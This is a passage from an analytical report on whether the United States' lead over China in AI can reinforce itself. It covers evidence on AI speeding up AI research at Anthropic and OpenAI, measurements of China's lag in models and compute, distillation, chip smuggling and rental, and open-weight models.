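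The policies did poorly against self-reinforcing progress partly because of how Sytsma defined them. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, so it can make λx negative only when λx starts below 0.06, as it does in about one in eight of the positive values he drew. A policy that lowered λx by 0.2 would stop far more of these gaps, but the simulations can't show whether any real policy would have that large an effect.

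Denial also requires the follower to control something the leader needs. If China led, the United States could try denial by withholding chips and chipmaking equipment. China would have a harder time denying advanced chips to the United States, whose companies design them.

### What else the RAND model leaves out

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace people perfectly in every kind of work. If some jobs still need people, extra AI adds less to output, which weakens any feedback that runs through deployment. In an appendix, he relaxes the assumption and finds that a lead can still reinforce itself, though probably on a different timetable. The assumption matters most in the early years, when people still do much of the work.

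The model also has only two blocs, with no trade in goods between them and no allies, so it doesn't cover Davidson's points about trade and self-sufficiency. It leaves out cases where a third country that makes lithography machines for both sides refuses to supply the leader, or where a group of followers pool their markets and research. Sytsma also assumes that AI works reliably and stays under human control.

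In Sytsma's economic model, a country can lead without having the best AI models. He suggests that China could gain a lasting economic advantage by deploying AI and building infrastructure on a larger scale, even if American models remained somewhat better. In that case, restricting China's access to frontier AI would not be enough to keep the United States ahead.

Davidson's argument and Sytsma's model both depend on three empirical questions. The first is how much, if at all, AI speeds up its own development. The second is how quickly rivals can copy or match the leader's advances, especially if they have fewer chips. The third is whether better models lead a country to use AI more productively, and whether that earns it enough to keep building more chips and factories than its rivals.

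## Does AI speed up its own development?

Considerable evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research appeared in late 2026, nearly all of it from inside two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. The speed-up matters for the balance between countries because, when progress is faster, a country that is the same number of months behind faces a wider gap in capability.

Suppose AI capability doubles every six months in two countries and the follower is six months behind, so the leader can do twice as much. Now suppose the leader has AI do most of its AI research and progresses four times as fast, doubling its capability every month and a half. If the follower stays six months behind, the leader will be four doublings ahead and can do 16 times as much.

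How far behind the follower ends up depends on when it speeds up too.

| When the follower speeds up | Gap after six months | Gap after a year | Lag after a year (time since the leader was at the follower's level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the same moment as the leader | 2 | 2 | 1.5 months |
| Six months later, when its models match those the leader started with | 16 | 16 | 6 months |
| Never | 16 | 128 | 10.5 months |

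A follower could speed up early by buying the leader's models, or by using its own if they are good enough. The lag would also shrink if the follower copied the leader's methods or if the leader paused.

### When progress feeds itself

AI can speed up research without causing a software intelligence explosion. Researchers use up the easy ideas first, so each improvement tends to take more work than the last. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether AI that did all the research would improve fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty without extra chips.

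Their answer turns on a number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles once. Software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If the next doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last one, the larger workforce finishes it sooner. The work grows by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) with each doubling, which gives these results if the first doubling takes six months:

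| *r* | Work for the next doubling, compared with the last | Time for the next doubling, compared with the last | Time for four doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 90 months |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 24 months |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 0.7 times | 15 months |

So if *r* is above 1, progress keeps accelerating until software reaches some limit, but if *r* is below 1, progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

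Eth and Davidson estimated *r* from how much past research had improved several kinds of software, such as computer vision. The estimates varied widely but were mostly above 1, and they concluded that the feedback could plausibly overcome diminishing returns, which is weaker than a forecast that it will. Researchers in those fields were also getting more computing power every year, so the estimates may credit research effort with some progress that came from computing power. Even if *r* is above 1, a country's lead reinforces itself (a positive λx, in Sytsma's terms) only if the country advances faster than others copy it.

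### Whether research runs short of chips

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. A company with enough compute for 100 experiments a month can still run only 100 if its research staff grows tenfold. The extra researchers could choose better experiments, catch bugs before a run starts or find ways to learn the same thing from a smaller model. How much this helps depends on how easily research labour can substitute for compute.

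In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can substitute for compute in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted all the compute available for research, labour was a good substitute. They then measured that compute relative to the size of the largest models, because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. This time labour and compute were complements, so more of one was of little use without more of the other. The data cover only four companies over a decade, and two reasonable ways of analysing them gave opposite answers.

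In the pessimistic version, research gets harder as frontier models grow, because each realistic experiment uses more chips. The largest training runs of 2025 had probably already passed 10^26 operations, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than that to train, according to figures Anthropic has since published, reported in IT之家's Chinese-language article *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. If training runs can stay this small, the same chips will be enough for a larger number of realistic experiments.

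In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability. He compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before post-training (lower is better). Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss, but their scores on a broad index of capabilities rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Post-training also uses chips, so better algorithms don't account for all of that difference.

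Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements fit together if a company needs many chips to discover a good algorithm but far fewer to use it. A country short of chips could then train a strong model once it knew the method, but would struggle to find it first. His colleague Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the search for algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

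OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their AI agents. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or 30 per cent of its compute, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The question was hypothetical, but the lower figure for compute suggests that compute is already at least as scarce as people. OpenAI expects compute to become a bigger constraint as others ease, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but by then OpenAI's researchers had both better agents and more compute, so it is hard to say which was responsible.

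### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed study of a single company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models themselves.

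Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as they had since March 2024. At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that other assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

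Unreleased models affect the result. Anthropic's earlier estimate was about 1.7, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* attributes the increase since then to newer internal models (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI). But when METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested, in which case some of the acceleration isn't real. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

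METR estimated, partly from evidence it could not publish, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October. If so, AI alone had made progress roughly 1.8 times as fast. Other causes probably contributed a lot to the acceleration in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher thought hiring had mattered most.

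Researchers themselves report much larger gains. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight, with good reason. In its 2025 trial, experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, although they thought it was making them faster. That trial used tools from early 2025, and newer ones are far better. Trials have since become harder to run, because many developers now refuse to do some tasks without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers METR (2026) surveyed were keeping such tasks out of the study, so METR's later estimate of the benefit was probably too low.

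Code output gives another rough indication. In the second quarter of 2026, people at Anthropic added eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this implies each researcher was getting more than twice as much done. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that the other work doesn't limit output so strictly. The argument fails if the new code is worth less than the old, which it may be, because people write programs they would once not have bothered with when coding takes almost no effort. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

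METR's estimate is worth taking seriously partly because the evaluators had not expected it. They thought a marked acceleration would be surprising because research gets harder and depends on compute, according to the German version of METR's report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Ryan Greenblatt, who researches AI risk, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

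Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. More than any other finding, the redactions weaken METR's conclusion that no shortage of ideas, compute or data seemed likely to stop progress in the next 12 months. Continued acceleration depends on that conclusion being correct, and METR was not confident in it because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times.

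### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for how much AI may speed up progress before the company has to take further precautions. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up as large but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under twofold in a private version of the report and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says the models Anthropic had in July might already have crossed the threshold.

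On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows either basis. The announcement is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic expects, but it adds little to METR's evidence about what has already happened.

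### What OpenAI's agents can do alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, reports how often the company's agents completed individual research tasks unaided. Between March and October, the share rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The results varied a great deal by type of task.

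| Type of task | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

If a project needed one task of each type, and success on one didn't affect success on another, the agents would complete the whole project without help only about 1.4 per cent of the time. People can step in where an agent fails, so the agents still save a lot of work. But for now OpenAI's researchers have to stay closely involved in nearly every project, and the tasks that agents do badly will take up a growing share of their time.

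The rise since March may also overstate how much the agents improved. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they learned to hand over only what agents do well, the success rate would rise even with the same model.

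People still supply most of the ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas in their own work. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage for long.

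OpenAI's progress has not accelerated nearly as much as Anthropic's seems to have. On its internal version of the Epoch index, OpenAI measured an improvement of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about 17 per cent faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimated for frontier models since late 2024. The comparison is rough because the periods overlap and the two versions of the index may differ. Still, OpenAI's agents were working 11 times as many hours per researcher in October as in May, and this increase in AI labour has not yet produced a comparable increase in measured progress.

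### Faster progress or an explosion

These studies make it likely that AI is speeding up AI research, perhaps twofold at Anthropic and less at OpenAI. An explosion would require each new generation of models to bring a bigger speed-up than the one before, on the same stock of chips. If AI doubled the speed of research and later models added nothing, progress would continue at twice the old rate. METR measured one change of pace over about a year, which is too short to tell whether the pace will keep rising.

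Neither company kept its number of chips constant, either. OpenAI's agents could work 11 times as many hours only because the company gave them the computing power to do so. Its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI at list prices each day in October, 62 per cent more than in September. Spending can't rise at that rate for long, so later gains will have to come from cheaper or better agents.

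Mowshowitz argues that a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is later, in March 2028. METR found that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it soon might. A trend based on AI assisting people may not hold once AI has to replace them, but METR's staff have recently been too cautious in this kind of forecast.

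### Whether followers speed up too

None of these studies measured how much AI speeds up research at a Chinese company. Measurements from Anthropic and OpenAI alone can't show whether the gap between the United States and China is widening, because the gap also depends on how much Chinese companies speed up. In the example at the start of this section, the leader keeps only a twofold advantage if its rival speeds up at the same moment.

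A follower's researchers would probably get less help from AI than the leader's, because their models would be older. OpenAI's agents completed half as many of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March as they did in October, which gives a rough idea of the effect a seven-month lag might have. Buying the leader's models would not remove the lag entirely, since companies use them internally before selling them. Anthropic, for example, held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. A follower with fewer chips would also have to choose between running more AI researchers and running more of their experiments.

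Rivals can also use some of what speeds up the leader. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly by saying that the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He has commercial reasons to keep such details secret, but he would have little to protect if competitors couldn't use them. Chinese developers can also use their own models for research, and those that used fraudulent accounts to distil Claude could use such accounts to get help with research.

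American companies might also choose to slow down. On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to build more capable ones. He also asked Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, according to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, which doubts that anyone outside Anthropic could verify the delay. If Chinese companies did not also wait, a 90-day rule could shrink a six-month American lead by up to half. The loss would probably be smaller, because American researchers could keep working with the previous model.

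## How fast do rivals catch up?

American companies can wait 90 days without losing their lead only if Chinese companies are more than 90 days behind. The gap is hard to measure, and predicting how long it will last is harder. But countries have been trying to protect technological leads for at least 300 years, and some have succeeded.

### Leads that ended and leads that lasted

Britain tried to protect its industrial lead by law. In 1719 Parliament made it a crime to recruit skilled workers for jobs abroad, and from 1774 it banned exports of textile machinery, later adding other machines. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in an English cotton mill, sailed to America having memorized the designs. By the end of 1790 he had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island, 19 years after Richard Arkwright founded his mill at Cromford. Parliament let skilled workers leave from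 1824 and allowed machinery exports freely from 1843. British industry stayed ahead for decades after its machines were copied, because Americans still lacked Britain's mechanics and ironworks.

The American monopoly on atomic weapons lasted just over four years, from the first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. American intelligence had thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, had given Moscow the design, and Soviet scientists copied it closely. Even with the design, they needed years to find uranium and build reactors to make plutonium.

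Stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, gave the United States a much longer lead. Its first, the F-117, entered service in 1983, and China's J-20 followed 34 years later, in 2017. A Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, had published the underlying theory in Moscow in 1962, and engineers at the American company Lockheed worked from a translation. The Soviet Union could not match American computing and precision manufacturing. Its collapse in 1991 prolonged the American lead, because Russia could not afford to try to catch up.

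The Dutch company ASML has a similar lead in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on chips. It delivered prototype machines in 2006, and chipmakers began using the technology for mass production around 2019. No other company sells such machines. The machine makes the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors that steer the light, and thousands of other suppliers provide parts. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell these machines to China.

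In all four cases, followers learned the main idea long before they could match the leader. The leader stayed ahead until they had the factories, materials and skills to use that idea. If Arbel and Tokson are right that knowledge of AI leaks easily, these cases suggest that the American lead in models will be short and that the lead in chips, which depend on ASML's machines, will be long.

### How far behind Chinese models are

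Several organisations have tried to measure the lead in models. Stanford University reports it in its yearly AI Index, and Caixin Global (2026) summarises the 2026 edition. Epoch AI tracks the lead with its capabilities index, and Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* covers an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models. CAISI (2026) assessed DeepSeek's V4 Pro in May, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that Z.ai, a Beijing company, released in June. Dan Wang, who writes about China's economy and technology, gives a range for the lead in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

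| Estimate | Period | Basis | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford AI Index | March 2026 | Users' votes between pairs of answers | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 | Scores on one benchmark, LiveBench | 3% |
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Many benchmarks combined | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Nine benchmarks, two of them not public | 8 months |
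| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Nine benchmarks, one of them not public | 6 months |
| Dan Wang | November 2026 | None given | 6 to 9 months |

The percentages, which make the lead look tiny, are hard to interpret. Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players, and the best models were rated around 1,500. A 2.7 per cent lead is therefore about 40 points, which means that voters prefer the American model in about 56 of every 100 comparisons. The percentage itself means nothing because the scale's zero is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the lead would shrink to 1.6 per cent, even though people would vote exactly as before.

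A lag is easier to understand in months, which Epoch calculates by checking how much earlier the leaders reached the follower's score. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 on the index when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on 18 November 2025, so K2.6 was five months behind.

CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It finds the capability of each model and the difficulty of each task that best fit all the results, using the formula

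*chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))*

It then puts capability on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

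In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old. Both comparisons can be accurate, because the two organisations chose different tests. V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent on three mathematics contests, which left GPT-5.5 little room to do better. On a private CAISI test that asks models to rewrite a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. The US government may like to see American models ahead, but CAISI chose its tests before it had the results, and it checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's score on a public science test.

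The fall in China's estimated lag from eight months in May to six in July doesn't show that China was catching up. CAISI's July assessment covered a different company's model and left out the abstract reasoning test, on which V4 Pro had scored 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 had scored 79.

### Why the choice of test matters so much

How far DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash trails Anthropic's models depends heavily on the test. In October 2026 it scored 81.1 on LiveBench, against 83.4 for Anthropic's model. Bloomberg's 3 per cent figure comes from these scores. The same month, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, gave an updated version of V4.1 Flash 32 points on its new index, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5.

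Artificial Analysis had just rebuilt the index so that 60 per cent of it depends on questions or answers that developers can't see. The best model led the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, by 3 points on the old version and 12 on the new one. This counts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The gap was widest on difficult academic questions and scientific research tasks, but K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, had the highest score of any model on one test of work in a computer terminal.

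Models may do better on public tests because developers train them for those tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that it is standard across the industry for AI companies to buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. It also suggests that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's August model, probably has a narrower range of abilities than the best American models. A company with few chips has good reason to concentrate on the abilities that people measure.

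Using the same tests year after year can also make a follower seem to have caught up even if the leader has moved on to harder work. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, points out that people design a benchmark to separate the models of its day, and developers then improve their models until nearly all of them score close to the maximum. Private tests of new abilities are probably a better guide to national power, because a government wants AI mainly for problems that nobody has already solved.

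### Kimi K3's rise and fall

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's test of front-end coding (building the part of a website that people see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) wrote that the American lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that by mid-September it ranked ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI.

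A rank does not show how far apart models are. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in August, K3 had 60 points on the old version of the index and Claude Opus 5 had 63. When several American models are a few points ahead, a Chinese model can drop many places without being much worse than the leader.

Estimates of the lag also depend on timing, and will be smaller just after a Chinese release than just before one. A follower that releases a major model every six months, each three months behind the leaders when it comes out, will be nine months behind just before its next release.

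K3 was also weaker at hacking than its overall rank suggested. Soon after its release, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI tested it in a simulated attack on a company's network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, models tried to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in about 20 cases and K3 in none. These differences matter for the claim that a few months' lead could be decisive in cyberattacks, because on this evidence K3 was well behind at hacking.

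By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the new index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The gap had grown from 12 points to 18 in a month, mostly because of a better American model. The earlier increase from 3 points to 12 came from changing the tests.

Wang's estimate of six to nine months is reasonable for late 2026. He gives no source, but it fits Epoch's average and both of CAISI's results. All of these figures compare public releases, so they probably understate the American lead in unreleased models.

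### The gap in compute

Wang writes that the United States has roughly seven times as much computing capacity as China, again without citing a source. The elevenfold gap that Anthropic mentions assumes tighter controls and comes from a study it doesn't name in its text. Anthropic also cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The forecast matches *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), in which Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations compared the two companies' published plans.

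The Huawei forecast implies a 25- to 50-fold gap, far more than Wang's sevenfold gap. One reason is that Chinese companies also use chips from other Chinese makers and American chips that they bought legally, smuggled in or rented abroad. The forecast also covers a year's production, while Wang's figure covers chips already in use. Still, the contrast suggests that China would have much less compute without American chips.

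If effective compute grows fourteenfold a year, as Negele and colleagues estimated, a follower with a seventh of the leader's compute would be about nine months behind. This rough calculation assumes that both countries have equally good algorithms and use the same share of their chips for training.

| Leader's compute relative to follower's | Where the ratio comes from | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 7 times | Wang's figure for today | 9 months |
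| 11 times | Study cited by Anthropic, with tighter controls | 11 months |
| 25 times | Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's | 15 months |
| 50 times | Huawei's output at 2% of Nvidia's | 18 months |

The first row is close to the observed lag. That supports Anthropic's view that chips are China's main constraint, although a calculation this simple could match by luck. The last two rows are extreme cases, since China has other chipmakers and Nvidia sells to the whole world, yet even they reach only 18 months. By the same arithmetic, Anthropic's upper figure of a 24-month lead would require a gap of nearly 200 times, so to reach it the United States would probably also have to keep its best algorithms from spreading.

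Nvidia's individual chips are also much faster than Huawei's. Tom's Hardware lists a peak speed of 2 petaflops for Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT in the number format chips use to run models efficiently (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). Nvidia's Rubin reaches 35 to 50 petaflops, depending on the type of work. But Rubin reads its memory only about five times as fast as the Ascend, and memory speed often limits how fast a model runs. China's disadvantage may therefore be smaller for using AI than for training it.

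Wang used to think China was better placed to win in the long run, but he has changed his mind over the past year, mainly because the compute gap keeps widening. He expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. Beijing has made the chip shortage worse for Chinese companies by restricting their purchases from Nvidia so that they buy from Chinese suppliers.

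### Whether electricity makes up for chips

China's clearest advantage is electricity. Since 2020 it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity, Wang reports, while the United States has added about 200. China has 39 nuclear power plants under construction and the United States has none. (Arbel and Tokson's claim that China added more capacity in 2024 than the whole American grid has must be wrong. Wang's figure works out at about 330 gigawatts a year, and the American grid has around 1,300.)

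But power is a small part of the cost of computing. A $30,000 chip that draws one kilowatt would use about $2,800 of electricity over four years of continuous use, at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. Even free power would therefore save less than a tenth of the combined cost of chip and electricity. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, accepts that cheap electricity helps China run less efficient chips, but argues that it can't replace the advanced chips and memory that China lacks.

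Electricity could matter more if American companies ran short of it. Their chips would sit unused until they had power, and that delay would help China. Wang says the United States has not matched China's ability to supply its data centres with power. For now, though, China has spare power and too few chips to use it, and building more power stations won't fix that.

### Copying models through their answers

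Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 per account. A busy programmer could easily send that many, which helps explain why such accounts are hard to spot.

The US government has since made the same charge. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted distillation activities", according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese developers dispute that distillation explains their progress. But Anthropic quotes a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" that the country's AI companies depend on.

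Nobody outside those companies knows how many months distillation saves them. One possible clue is K3's poor results in hacking, which The Decoder suggests distillation may explain. American companies block many requests for help with cyberattacks, so a rival that trains on their models' answers would see few good examples. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 six months behind overall and only four months behind in hacking, so Z.ai must have found another way to train that skill.

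American companies are now making distillation harder. Anthropic described new defences in October, and developers increasingly hide the reasoning their models produce before answering. A model trained only on another model's final answers learns less than one that also sees the reasoning. DeepSeek is reportedly already struggling with these measures. If distillation matters as much as Anthropic thinks, Chinese models should fall further behind over the next few releases. If they don't, distillation was probably never the main reason they kept up.

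### Smuggled and rented chips

In the largest smuggling case that Anthropic cites, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. If a server with eight chips costs $400,000, that is about 50,000 chips. These would be a huge supply for one developer, but they are far fewer than the nearly 900,000 chips the US government has approved for sale. The government's approvals may therefore matter more than any single smuggling ring.

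Renting chips was simpler, because American law controlled their sale but not their remote use. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained their flagship models in South-East Asian data centres on chips they could not legally import. The Institute for Progress estimates that rented chips provide 24 per cent of China's AI compute. If Wang's sevenfold gap includes them in China's total, losing them all would widen the gap to about ninefold.

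The tighter American chip rules may have begun to work. Tom's Hardware cites reports from late November that Z.ai had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and that data centres in the region had spare capacity. But a few weeks is too short a time to judge, and DeepSeek is responding by moving its software to Huawei's chips.

People can also carry knowledge to another country, as Slater did when he moved to Rhode Island. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, is one of several prominent researchers who returned to China from the United States. But most researchers stay in the leading country. Qian reports that of 100 Chinese-born or Chinese-trained AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. She estimates that salaries at Chinese AI companies are roughly an eighth of those at American ones. Britain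 had to forbid its mechanics to leave, while American companies keep most of their researchers by offering more money and chips. Still, a few departures may be enough to spread an important method.

### Falling costs and open weights

A follower also spends less than the leader did to reach the same level. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs the leader's customers $1 today would cost 22 cents in seven months.

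Cheaper AI also reduces the effect of a chip shortage. If the whole fall in price came from needing less computing, a country with a seventh of the leader's chips could, after nine months, run as many copies of a given model as the leader can today. Some of the fall comes from better chips and price competition, so the wait would be longer, and the leader would be running a better model by then.

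Chinese developers are no longer the only ones offering low prices. On Artificial Analysis's new index, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came within 4 points of Claude Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost per task. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with a small OpenAI model of similar ability and found that DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, though it cost 41 per cent more on one.

For countries with no frontier developer, the lag of open-weight models matters more than China's overall lag, because these are the models they can run on their own chips. Epoch AI put the open-weight lag at four months on average between January and May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a similar September estimate by Mozilla. Four months may be too low, because Epoch also found an average gap of 8 points on its index and reports that the frontier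 rises by 14 points a year. At that rate, gaining 8 points would take about seven months.

Epoch estimates that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Tom's Hardware repeats this figure as if it applied to AI in general. The UK AI Security Institute had earlier estimated a lag of four to seven months for open models, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. The open-weight lag therefore seems to have shrunk during 2025, but it is hard to tell whether it has changed since. The newest Chinese models may also reach other countries late. Z.ai, for example, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because people might use the model for hacking.

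### How to tell whether the lag is changing

An index that changes its tests can't show a trend unless someone also runs the older models on the new version. One strong release isn't enough to show a trend either. Since 2023, the Chinese lag on Epoch's index has varied between 4 and 14 months, so a change from seven months to five or nine is within the normal range. A real change would have to persist through several releases from more than one company, and it should also appear on private tests, where developers can't train for the questions.

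The lag can next be measured from Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. If a Chinese model first matches its 65 points on the same version of the index in June 2027, the lag will be seven months, the same as the average from 2023 to 2025. If one does so before March 2027, the lag will be shorter than any in Epoch's records. If it takes until November 2027, the lag will be a year, the low end of what Anthropic hopes tighter controls can achieve. If it takes until after January 2028, the lag will be longer than at any time since 2023.

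## Do better models make a country stronger?

A country that is seven months ahead in models still has to turn them into goods, discoveries or weapons. For example, a shipyard that wants to build frigates faster first needs access to a good model, which the developer or a government may refuse. Its engineers then have to use the model for their main work, and its managers have to reorganize the yard so that finished designs reach the steel cutters sooner. The model may greatly speed up the design work, but the yard still needs steel, cranes and welders. The navy then has to test the frigate and train a crew before the ship can go to sea and make the country stronger.

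### What slow steps do to a fast model

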